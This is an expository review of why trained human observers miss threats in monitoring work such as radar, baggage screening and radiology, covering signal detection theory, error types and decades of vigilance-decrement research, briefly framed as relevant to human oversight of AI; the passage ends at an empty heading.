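# Why trained observers miss threats in monitoring tasks, and what this means for human oversight of AI

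## Monitoring tasks and the measurement of missed threats

In a monitoring task, a person watches a display or goes through a series of images to report occasional threats. Radar operators, airport baggage screeners, radiologists reading mammograms and guards watching surveillance screens all do this kind of work, as do the growing number of people who check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has flagged, passed or done. Psychologists call it a *hit* when the observer reports a threat that is there, a *miss* when the observer fails to report it, and a *false alarm* when the observer reports a threat that is not there.

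Training and good intentions reduce misses but don't eliminate them. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, cites an estimate that breast cancer screening misses 20 to 30% of cancers. Some of those cancers are visible in the image once someone points them out. Since the 1940s, experimental psychologists have studied why people overlook threats in front of them. This research matters for AI because plans for overseeing it often depend on a person at a screen noticing when something goes wrong.

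### Watching, searching and supervising

In continuous monitoring, a radar or CCTV (closed-circuit television) operator watches a changing scene, and the event that matters may last only a few seconds. According to *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze*, a 2024 study of people viewing surveillance footage, the CCTV operator's task is to spot hostile intentions early enough for someone to step in. Nobody can do this for a whole wall of screens. In the live control room that *Looking for trouble* describes, operators spent very little time searching the wall and worked largely from a single "spot monitor" showing one camera. This is a sensible adaptation, since earlier experiments had found that performance dropped with only four screens, and the control room had more than 40. But it also means an operator can miss an event because it happened on another camera.

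Studies of monitoring usually define an "expert" as someone who has done the job. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, an experiment on security monitoring, defined experience as having monitored CCTV footage before. *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* suggests that trained operators likely have an advantage in "knowing what to look for", but there is little evidence on whether they detect more threats. A 2025 review, *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, found only four studies that compared trained observers with lay people on threats in video, and one of those compared eight operators with eight members of the public.

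Other observers work through a series of images and judge each one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how baggage screeners either clear a bag or reject it for a hand search, often within about six seconds. The X-ray machine colors materials by atomic number, so most explosives appear orange, as do food and fabric, while metal appears blue. Where objects overlap, the machine averages them, so a metal item lying across an organic one can appear green, a color neither has alone. A screener may reject a bag without having seen a weapon, because the bag is too cluttered to rule one out.

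Expertise is more formal in baggage screening and radiology. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested screeners certified by a national aviation authority under European rules. Those in the first of its two experiments had between 2 and 26 years on the job. Radiologists are physicians with years of specialist training. Screeners and radiologists usually control their own pace, because the image stays up until they move on, so they can miss a threat by moving on too soon.

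In a growing number of jobs, a machine does the detecting and a person supervises it. *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a guide from CPNI, then the British government's advisory body on protecting infrastructure, lists automatic detection systems alongside camera feeds and colleagues as the operator's sources of information. The supervisor has to catch both the threat itself and the machine's failure to flag it. "Expert" normally means qualified in the underlying work, as a pilot or a radiologist is, and not necessarily practised at catching the machine's mistakes. Those mistakes may be too rare for anyone to get much practice.

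### Why misses are hard to count

Observers usually learn of a false alarm when the hand search turns up a hair dryer or the biopsy comes back clean. A miss prompts no such check. Wolfe notes that a patient with an overlooked tumor may leave the clinic and never return, and a passenger with an undetected knife has no reason to mention it. Records of real work therefore include a fair number of hits and false alarms, but they include misses only where harm came to light later.

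Researchers can measure missed threats in several ways, each with a drawback. They can go back to old images after a cancer has appeared, but a reader who knows where the tumor grew will see more in the earlier image than the first reader could. They can ask a panel of specialists to judge what the images show, although Wolfe remarks that it is surprisingly hard to get radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious. They can also plant threats themselves, as airports do with *threat image projection*, which inserts artificial guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. In one study of working screeners that Donnelly and colleagues mention, 4% of images contained an inserted threat. Real weapons are rarer than that, so the resulting hit rate is for a somewhat easier task than finding real weapons.

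Even when the correct answers are known, a single accuracy figure can hide the misses. The radiologist L. H. Garland discovered this in the 1940s. Berlin's *Radiologic errors past present and future* (2014) reports his finding that experienced readers missed 30% of the chest films that showed disease and wrongly found disease in 2% of the films that did not. At those rates, a reader given 100 films, 10 of which show disease, makes about five mistakes and is about 95% accurate, but misses three of the ten sick patients. If one item in a hundred is a threat, an observer who reports nothing is right 99% of the time.

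### Signal detection theory

The standard way to separate these matters is *signal detection theory*, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the theory's central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in the nineteenth century that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time because the nervous system is noisy.

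A screener looking at a bag forms an impression of how weapon-like its contents are, which we can treat as a number, the *evidence*. Bags with weapons produce more evidence on average, but a harmless tangle of cables may look more like a weapon than a knife seen edge-on. Plotted over many bags, the evidence forms two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for harmless bags and one for bags with weapons. The screener has to set a cutoff, the *criterion*, and reject every bag whose evidence exceeds it. The hit rate, H, is the share of the weapon curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the harmless curve above it.

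As long as the curves overlap, an observer who is wide awake and looking in the right place will still miss some threats, because some happen to produce weak evidence. Moving the line down catches more of them but also produces more false alarms. Reducing both misses and false alarms at the same time requires moving the curves further apart.

The theory describes an observer with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion measure, c, is the distance of the line from the point midway between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

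d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c is *conservative*, meaning that the observer requires more evidence before reporting a threat, and a negative c is *liberal*. Some papers define c without the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Medical papers can also confuse readers because they use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate.

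If the harmless curve is centered at 0 and the weapon curve at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, sensitivity is 2. An observer with c = 0 draws the line midway, at 1. About 84% of the weapon curve and 16% of the harmless curve lie above that line. The formulas give the same values, with d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½(1 − 1) = 0.

Suppose the observer becomes more cautious about raising alarms and moves the line up to 2, so that c = 1. Half of the weapon curve and 2.3% of the harmless curve now lie above the line. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.023) is about −2, d′ is still 2. The observer now misses half of all weapons instead of a sixth, but is as good as before at telling a weapon from a hair dryer. A manager who saw only the hit rate would probably conclude that the screener had stopped paying attention, and might order more training in recognizing weapons, although the screener had just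 become less willing to reject a bag.

Radiology made practical use of the distinction. Garland had also noticed that radiologists classified the same film differently, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this became less puzzling once researchers saw that it was partly due to different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all films with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one.

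### Prevalence and the share of alarms that are real

Unlike the measures so far, the share of alarms that are real depends on *prevalence*, the share of inspected items that contain a threat. If prevalence is 1%, 10,000 bags include 100 weapons. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the screener catches about 84 of them and also flags about 1,570 of the 9,900 harmless bags. Of roughly 1,655 alarms, 84 are real, or about 5%.

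The table shows three observers with the same sensitivity, d′ = 2, who differ only in where they draw the line.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Weapons missed per 10,000 bags | False alarms per 10,000 bags | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1 (liberal) | 98% | 50% | 2 | 4,950 | 2% |
| c = 0 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| c = 1 (conservative) | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 225 | 18% |

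An observer has to let many weapons through to make alarms reliable, or stop half of the queue to miss almost none. Real prevalence can be even lower. Wolfe gives three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, and at that rate the observer in the middle row would be right in about 2% of alarms. Donnelly and colleagues point out that baggage screeners are a little better off than the rarity of bombs implies, because they also look for liquids and other banned items that people do pack. The best criterion for rare threats depends on how serious each kind of error is.

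### Limits of the two measures

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves have the same width, which is apparently not true for baggage X-rays. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 certified screeners judge 128 bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. In some blocks the screeners worked as they would at the checkpoint, and in others they were told to clear a bag only if they could recognize every object in it as harmless. The analysis excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behavior. Among the rest, the stricter instruction raised the hit rate for items familiar from training from 79% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Computed with the usual formula, d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if the instruction had made the screeners worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

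The more plausible reading is that the formula was wrong for the task. Prohibited items vary a great deal in difficulty, which would stretch the weapon curve. A measure called dₐ allows for this with a ratio s, the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the weapon curve:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

This measure equals d′ when s is 1. With s set at 0.6, a value taken from earlier studies, the screeners scored 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the liberal one, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second experiment, 122 screeners rated their confidence in each answer, and the s estimated from those ratings averaged 0.54, so the weapon curve was nearly twice as wide as the harmless one. The authors warn against assuming that s has this value in every setting. Still, a reported change in d′ is weak evidence of a change in ability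 if the criterion moved at the same time.

In long watches, it can be hard to tell a fall in sensitivity from a more conservative criterion. A fall in sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a more conservative criterion lowers both, so the false alarm rate can distinguish them, provided there are some false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that classic watch-keeping experiments produce hardly any, and a rate that starts at zero cannot fall. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion also fail when the rate is zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers commonly replace a zero rate with half a false alarm divided by the number of harmless items, which makes the calculation possible but adds no information. This is one reason psychologists still dispute what declines during a long watch.

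### Search, recognition and decision errors

Sensitivity and criterion summarize an observer's answers but don't show at what stage the observer missed a particular threat. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody studied this by recording the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancerous. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes the resulting classification of misses into three types. In a *search error*, the clinician's eyes never land on the nodule. In a *recognition error*, they land on it briefly, with no sign that the clinician noticed it. In a *decision error*, the clinician looks at the nodule for a long time or repeatedly, but judges it harmless or otherwise doesn't report it.

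*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes recognition errors from decision errors by how long the clinician's gaze stayed within 2.8 degrees of the missed nodule. Less than 600 milliseconds counts as a recognition error, and anything longer counts as a decision error. By this rule, about 30% of the misses were search errors, in which the clinician never looked at the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so in about 70% of misses the clinician had looked directly at the nodule without reporting it.

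The categories are useful but less precise than the percentages suggest. A single time limit may misclassify some misses because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in images with several targets. Search errors are also hard to identify, since people can detect things slightly to the side of where they are looking. In the baggage experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, the eye tracker recorded a look at only 71 to 74% of the familiar items, yet the screeners reported 79 to 90% of them, so they must have detected some items without a recorded look.

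The mix of errors also changes with the type of image. A CT scan shows the body as a stack of slices, which removes much of the overlap that makes a flat X-ray ambiguous but gives the reader far more to look through. Wu and Wolfe see hints that decision errors become less common and search errors more common as a result. However, *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that readers of virtual fly-throughs of the colon made mostly recognition errors and almost no search errors. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, found that readers rarely missed a nodule without having looked at it. The 1978 proportions are best treated as a finding about chest films.

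Observers cannot reliably report which error they made. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. Their marks were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked. So a radiologist who sincerely reports checking the whole lung may be mistaken.

The known causes of misses affect different stages of this sequence. During a long watch, an observer may have *lapses*, moments of not processing the display at all, so a threat can pass before search or recognition begins. Reliance on automation cuts the search short, since a person who trusts the machine to flag threats may never examine an image it hasn't flagged. It can also sway the decision of someone who does examine the image. Observers mostly miss unexpected objects at the recognition stage, because they look at the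 object while expecting something else. Rarity affects every stage. Donnelly and colleagues report that when targets are scarce, people look at fewer objects, reach the target later and more often fail to identify it once they are looking at it. Ambiguous evidence causes misses at the decision stage, when the observer has seen the object and must decide whether it counts as a threat.

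## Falling detection during long watches, from 1948

Time on watch was the first cause of missed threats that psychologists studied in the laboratory. During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while a radar observer watched a screen for blips from German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies monitoring research to tank crews, these observers had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force (RAF) asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on in 1943, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He published his main results in 1948. Psychologists now call the fall in detection over time on a monitoring task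 the *vigilance decrement*.

### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to its most monotonous features. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the display as a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. About 12 times in 20 minutes, the pointer took a double step, and the observer had to report it. Roughly one movement in a hundred was a signal, and each signal lasted less than a second. Mackworth left the observer alone in the room for two hours, because a radar operator would also have worked alone.

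He then compared the four half-hours of the watch. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reports in *Perception and Communication* (1958) that detection was considerably better in the first half-hour than in any of the others. According to the National Academies' review, detection fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the remaining hour and a half.

Mackworth found the same pattern with a simulated radar screen, and when observers listened for an occasional longer tone among regular bursts of tone. After hearing about the results, the RAF sorted its records of submarine detections by how long the operator had been on watch. Broadbent writes that these records showed a similar rapid drop, so the decline was not limited to the clock test or the laboratory.

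Later work suggests that most of the decline in detection happens early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies that used simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a brief flash, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses. Teichner assumed that tired eyes were the cause but did not test this. He complained that researchers usually reported detection in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline. His later analysis, cited by the National Academies, found that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. If so, limiting shifts to half an hour would not prevent much of the loss.

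### What restored performance

Rest worked best. When two men alternated half-hour turns at the clock, detection stayed roughly constant for the whole two hours. Broadbent concluded that whatever causes the decline must disappear quickly with rest, unlike ordinary physical exhaustion. Much shorter pauses can also help. In an experiment H. M. Jenkins published in 1958, detection declined much less among observers who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes than among those who watched without a pause.

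Mackworth also tried telephoning the observer after an hour to ask him to do even better for the rest of the test. Detection returned to its initial level, then fell again over the next half-hour. Shalev notes, however, that having to wait for the call lowered performance overall.

The benefit of feedback lasted longer. When observers heard over a loudspeaker after each signal whether they had caught or missed it, detection held up for the full two hours. More recently, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found a partial benefit over 18 minutes. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity (d′) fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. Observers given feedback also became less reluctant to report a signal than the comparison group did. Feedback like this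 is rarely possible in real monitoring jobs, because someone has to know about a miss to report it.

The stimulant benzedrine also prevented the decline, while dummy tablets had no effect. D. C. Fraser found that the decline could be prevented just by having the experimenter stay in the room. He noticed this by accident, when the usual decline failed to appear in a study of something else, and then confirmed it in a direct comparison.

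Some plausible remedies failed to stop detection from falling. Mackworth gave one group a second display, a map with a moving pointer, and told them to be especially alert when the pointer entered a danger area. Their detection declined like everyone else's. In 1956, Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had observers press one key for each ordinary step of the clock and another for each double step. This kept their hands busy every second, but detection still fell, so idleness cannot be the whole cause.

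Detection also depended on how long the signal lasted. Fraser projected a series of circles and asked observers to report the occasional larger one. Detection declined when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. In an earlier test by Broadbent, observers watched twenty dials for a dangerous reading that stayed until they responded, and they responded as quickly at the end of the session as at the beginning. The vigilance decrement is therefore mainly a problem for people who watch for brief events, such as CCTV operators, and less clearly one for someone judging an X-ray image that stays on the screen. Duration isn't the only factor, though. In Mackworth's radar test, detection fell even though signals lasted four seconds, possibly because observers had to search a wide area for them.

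### Three accounts of what declines

Mackworth had counted missed signals, which did not show what had changed in the observer. If control room operators have merely become more reluctant to report, a supervisor could ask them to report anything doubtful and accept more false alarms. If they have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, the same request would catch some of the missed signals, but with more false alarms for each one than before. It would not help when an operator has stopped watching.

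At a symposium in 1961, Broadbent argued that detections fall during a watch because observers become more reluctant to report signals. Until then, most researchers, including him, had treated false alarms as guesses and used them only to correct the hit rate. But his colleague W. P. Colquhoun had noticed that in some experiments false alarms fell along with hits. To Broadbent, this looked like a criterion becoming more conservative while sensitivity stayed the same. He and Margaret Gregory published supporting experiments in 1963, in which sensitivity (d′) held steady over the watch and the criterion rose. Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the dispute, that hits did not decline in that study, so it showed the criterion rising but not the fall in detections this was meant to explain.

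In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that sensitivity does fall. Their observers watched a continuously moving clock hand for a brief pause, which was the signal. Signal detection theory is hard to apply to such a display because it has no separate harmless events to count. Mackworth and Taylor therefore marked off the clock face in five-second sections and let observers respond only at the end of each, so every section without a pause counted as one opportunity for a false alarm.

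Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965) reports that in one group of observers working under this rule, hits fell from 70% in the first ten minutes of an hour's watch to 44% in the last ten. The false-alarm rate was 1.4% both times. By the usual formula, d′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.0. A more conservative criterion alone could have reduced hits that far, but it should also have reduced false alarms to about 0.2%.

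One objection is that the experimenters invented the five-second section. A pause lasted about a fifth of a second, so observers may have made many silent decisions in each section, and the true rate of false alarms per decision would then be much lower. Jane Mackworth recalculated the results as if observers had decided about thirty times as often. The values of d′ rose considerably, but their fall over the hour shrank only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.59 in the group just described. Letting other observers respond whenever they liked also made little difference. She and Taylor had also found a decline with *forced choice*, in which the observer must pick out where the signal occurred, so willingness to report plays no part.

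Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. They presented a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked observers to report the slightly brighter ones, giving a judgment and a confidence level after every flash. They found no sign of a fall in d′. Their best explanation for the conflict with other results was that sensitivity falls only when the task requires difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate consider this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found the decline in tasks both easier and harder than Broadbent and Gregory's.

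By 1970, John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, and A. B. Kristofferson could list more than ten studies in which sensitivity (d′) did not fall. Most of the evidence that it did fall came from Jane Mackworth and Taylor's continuous clock. Her follow-up experiments suggested that the result depended on the task. With flashes of light, d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. When she compared clocks, it fell with the continuous one but seemed to hold steady with the jumping one, which Norman Mackworth had used in the task that started the field.

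In 1963, H. J. Jerison and R. M. Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. An observer may look away, doze off, or keep looking at the screen while thinking about something else. During such a lapse, the observer detects no signals but also raises no false alarms. Whether lapses come from exhausted mental resources or a wandering mind is a separate debate.

Lapses are easy to mistake for the other two changes. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a neutral criterion catches 84% of signals and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless events. Later in the watch, the observer performs just as well when paying attention, but is not paying attention for a quarter of the time. Hits fall to 63% and false alarms to 12%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.42, so a researcher would wrongly report that the observer had become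 less sensitive and more conservative.

### Fast events and comparison against memory

Raja Parasuraman studied which tasks reduce sensitivity. He and D. R. Davies had sorted the published experiments by the sense involved, the number of sources to monitor, the rate of events and the type of comparison. The type of comparison turned out to matter. In a *simultaneous* task, everything the observer needs is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a *successive* task, the observer has to compare the event with a remembered standard, as when both lights are slightly dimmer than usual.

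In a 1979 paper, Parasuraman tested the idea with sounds. In the simultaneous task, each event was a burst of noise and the target was a tone hidden in it. In the successive task, each event was a tone and the target was a slightly louder one. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, for three periods of 15 minutes. He doubled the number of targets at the faster rate so the chance of any one sound being a target stayed the same. He asked for a confidence rating after every sound, which gives a better estimate of sensitivity than yes-or-no answers.

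Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations, so observers almost certainly became more conservative about reporting signals in each. Sensitivity fell only when fast events were combined with successive comparison.

Finding a tone in noise may differ from judging loudness in more ways than its demand on memory, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. Observers looked for a dimming of both lights, a dimming of one, or a small circle inside one of them. Hits fell in all three tasks, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when both lights dimmed and the observer had to remember how bright they normally were. Swets classed events as "fast" if they came at least once every 2.5 seconds. In the published studies, even the combination of fast events and a demand on memory did not always reduce sensitivity.

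This view lasted until 1995, when Judi See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided the difference by the square root of the mean square error for the effect of time, a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71, and the vast majority of conditions showed a decline. See and colleagues concluded that observers lose sensitivity in many more situations than Parasuraman had thought.

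Their figures, as Klein and Feltmate reproduce them, are hard to reconcile with Parasuraman's rule. The 45 conditions with fast events, successive comparison and simple sensory signals had an average effect of 0.72. But 30 conditions with fast events, simultaneous comparison and the same type of signal averaged 0.74, and seven slow ones averaged 0.91, although the rule predicted little or no loss in either group. Some other categories contained too few conditions to be informative, and one contained only a single condition.

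The rule still held in part. See and colleagues also separated sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from cognitive ones, such as a particular digit. For successive tasks with sensory signals, the kind Parasuraman had studied, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous tasks with cognitive signals, it rose to about 0.5. For the other two combinations, it fell slightly as events came faster.

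### When there are too few false alarms

Any fault in how the original researchers calculated d′ carries over into a meta-analysis. Swets and Kristofferson warned in 1970 that most vigilance experiments produced too few false alarms, and they recommended weaker signals and a false-alarm rate above 2%. Teichner thought the problem so serious that he left signal detection measures out of his analysis.

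In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek used this old concern to challenge the evidence for sensitivity loss. They argued that a false-alarm rate that starts at zero cannot fall, so a more conservative criterion reduces only the hit rate, which lowers the calculated d′ even if sensitivity has not changed.

To see how large the illusion can be, suppose that a signal is easy to see, with a true d′ of 4. The evidence centers on 0 for harmless events and on 4 for signals. The observer reports anything above 3 at the start of the watch but grows more cautious and reports only what exceeds 4 by the end. With 200 harmless events in each of these two periods, the researcher most likely records no false alarms in either and applies the usual correction, which counts zero as half a false alarm.

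| | Start of watch | End of watch |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 4 | 4 |
| Evidence required for a report | 3 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| True false-alarm rate | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| False alarms expected in 200 harmless events | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| False alarms recorded | 0 | 0 |
| Rate entered in the formula | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Calculated d′ | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The false-alarm rate fell by a factor of about 40, but the experiment could not detect the drop. The formula therefore attributes some of the lost hits to a one-unit fall in sensitivity and captures only half of the real change in the criterion.

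Thomson, Besner and Smilek supported the argument with an experiment. Observers watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the non-target words named everyday objects, which observers were unlikely to mistake for animals. For the other group, some of the non-target words named creatures without four legs. These *lures* were as common as the targets and tempting enough to cause false alarms.

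When the researchers calculated the measures from all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more conservative. When they compared responses to targets with responses to lures only, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the conservative shift remained. They concluded that the general idea of a vigilance decrement due mainly to lost sensitivity "has little basis in empirical fact."

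This is a strong conclusion to draw from the argument and one experiment with familiar words. Fraulini and colleagues objected in 2017 to the theory, the methods and the procedure. Klein and Feltmate agree with them in particular that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature. The title of the 2016 paper refers only to "modern" vigilance tasks, which are often short and easy. Mackworth and Taylor's 1963 experiments had a substantial number of false alarms in most conditions, and their forced-choice result did not depend on the criterion. Parasuraman's confidence ratings also gave him more information than a near-zero false-alarm rate would have. The floor effect can explain away many reported losses of sensitivity, but probably not the ones that Mackworth, Taylor and Parasuraman found.

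More false alarms would improve the measurements, but they would also change the task, since real operators may go a whole shift without one. Jerison described a disagreement with the psychologist Don Norman, who thought experimenters should alter the situation until observers made enough false alarms. Jerison replied that the shortage was characteristic of watch-keeping, and that removing it might remove what they were trying to study.

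As a compromise, Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a task in which images appear one after another, nine in ten for 800 milliseconds and the rest for 1,120. Observers respond to the longer ones. Detection falls within about three minutes, compared with half an hour on Mackworth's clock, so researchers could repeat the decline many times in a session and collect more false alarms. Rewards or instructions could also make observers more willing to respond. But so far, studies using this task have also had low false-alarm rates and have reported only hits.

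### Psychometric curves and lapses

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are two numbers, so they cannot determine three unknowns. To separate sensitivity, criterion and lapses, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal. They plotted how often observers reported a signal at each strength, from barely visible to obvious, which gives an S-shaped *psychometric curve*. They then compared the curves from early and late in the watch.

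The three changes affect the curve differently. An observer with a more conservative criterion needs a stronger signal before reporting it, so the whole curve shifts toward stronger signals, but the observer still reports obvious ones. An observer with lower sensitivity finds it harder to tell strong signals from weak ones, so the curve becomes less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer who isn't processing the display misses even obvious signals. The method therefore needs obvious signals, because repeated misses on them point to lapses, while a miss on a faint signal could have any of the three causes.

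McCarley and Yamani found strong evidence for all three changes. Over the watch, observers became less sensitive, more conservative and more likely to lapse. This partly supported each side of the dispute but did not end it.

In 2022, however, Rafael Román-Caballero, Elisa Martín-Arévalo and Juan Lupiáñez applied the same method to data from a large study that compared laboratory and online versions of an attention test. In one part of the test, people must notice when an arrow appears slightly above or below its usual position. The original analysis had shown a highly significant fall in sensitivity. Using psychometric curves, the three researchers found evidence for lapses instead.

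The result shows that what looks like a clear loss of sensitivity in a conventional analysis can look like something else once the analysis allows for lapses. It doesn't show that McCarley and Yamani were wrong about their own data, which were different. The original study had also used A′, which many researchers chose over d′ to avoid some of its assumptions. In simulations that McCarley, Yamani and S. Gyles published in 2021, A′ declined whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, although the simulated observers' sensitivity stayed the same.

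Hemmerich and colleagues conclude from the later psychometric studies that only the conservative shift and the lapses are robust contributors to the vigilance decrement. Their conclusion is not entirely independent, because Martín-Arévalo, Lupiáñez and Fernando Luna are coauthors, and Luna led the study that supplied the data for the reanalysis.

Klein and Feltmate are more cautious. In an earlier experiment with a version of the same attention test, they had reported a small but statistically significant fall in A′, from 0.905 to 0.886, a result they now doubt. They accept that lapses, guessing and a shortage of false alarms can each make sensitivity appear to fall. But they think it is unwarranted to reject a real loss of sensitivity in every kind of monitoring, and they want researchers to redo the classifications by Parasuraman and by See with methods that avoid these artifacts. For now,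 the conservative shift has the broadest support, and the evidence for lapses is good but comes from only a few studies. A real loss of sensitivity remains most plausible where events come fast and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard.

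## Competing explanations of the decline and tests at work, from the 1980s

Late in a watch, observers lapse more often and demand more evidence before they report a signal. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have disagreed about whether this happens because observers use up mental resources the task requires, or because they still have those resources but stop applying them. The answer affects how monitoring work should be designed, since observers who have used up their resources need rest, while those whose attention has drifted may need more to do or a better reason to stay attentive.

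### Depleted resources

Most vigilance researchers treat attention as a limited supply that continuous use drains. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) traces the idea to Daniel Kahneman's 1973 work, and Davies and Parasuraman applied it to monitoring in 1982. On this account, the observer has to process every event, and on a long watch the next event arrives before the observer has recovered from the last. Detection should therefore decline most steeply when events come fast and strain memory, which is roughly what Parasuraman had found. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) also cites studies in which blood flow in the brain fell along with detection during the watch.

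Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that monitoring is stressful and takes hard mental work. Observers commonly report more distress and less engagement after a watch than before it. These reports fit the depletion account but can't establish it, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is also hard work.

The main objection to depletion theory is that it is circular. If a drop in performance is the only evidence that a resource has run low, the resource cannot explain the drop. David Navon made this objection in 1984, and it persists. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) describes the theory as qualitative and vague at best.

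### Boredom, wandering minds and better things to do

In 1997, Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do, so the observer gradually stops attending and continues the task automatically. They studied this with the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), in which people press a key for every digit except 3. Pressing soon becomes automatic, so a press on a 3 suggests that the person was not thinking about the digits.

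If monotony is the cause, a more demanding or more varied task should reduce the decline, whereas depletion theory predicts that extra demands will make it worse. There is evidence for both predictions. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and others in which harder tasks produced steeper declines. One study found a pronounced decline at low and high mental load but none in between, which would reconcile the two theories. Later work has not always reproduced this result.

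In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that neither theory explains the full range of findings and offered a third. They assumed that the total supply of mental resources stays constant and that mind wandering is the mind's default state. Keeping resources on the task takes *executive control*, the ability to direct one's own attention toward a goal. As this control weakens over the watch, resources shift to unrelated thoughts, so mind wandering should rise as performance falls. If the supply were running down instead, less should be left for mind wandering, which also uses resources.

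This theory does not explain well why control should fade when the resources remain. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested it and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. But Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as relatively small, and cite another study in which executive control did not decline at all.

In 2013, Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and colleagues suggested that people weigh, mostly without noticing, what they gain from continuing a task against what they could gain from doing something else. After an hour of watching for a signal that hardly ever comes, almost anything else seems more worthwhile, so the observer makes less effort. Under this theory, unlike depletion, a reason to try harder should restore performance immediately, without rest. Rewards do improve detection, but only briefly. Mackworth's telephone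 call had much the same effect in the 1940s.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple depletion account, in which a used-up resource is not restored during the task, but depletion could still hold if the brain has a reserve. One proposal is that active neurons run short of glucose during a long task, while neighboring cells store glycogen that the brain can draw on when the effort seems worth it. Hemmerich and colleagues note that researchers have not yet shown that these fuels play a causal role in the decline.

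### Breaks, thought probes and models

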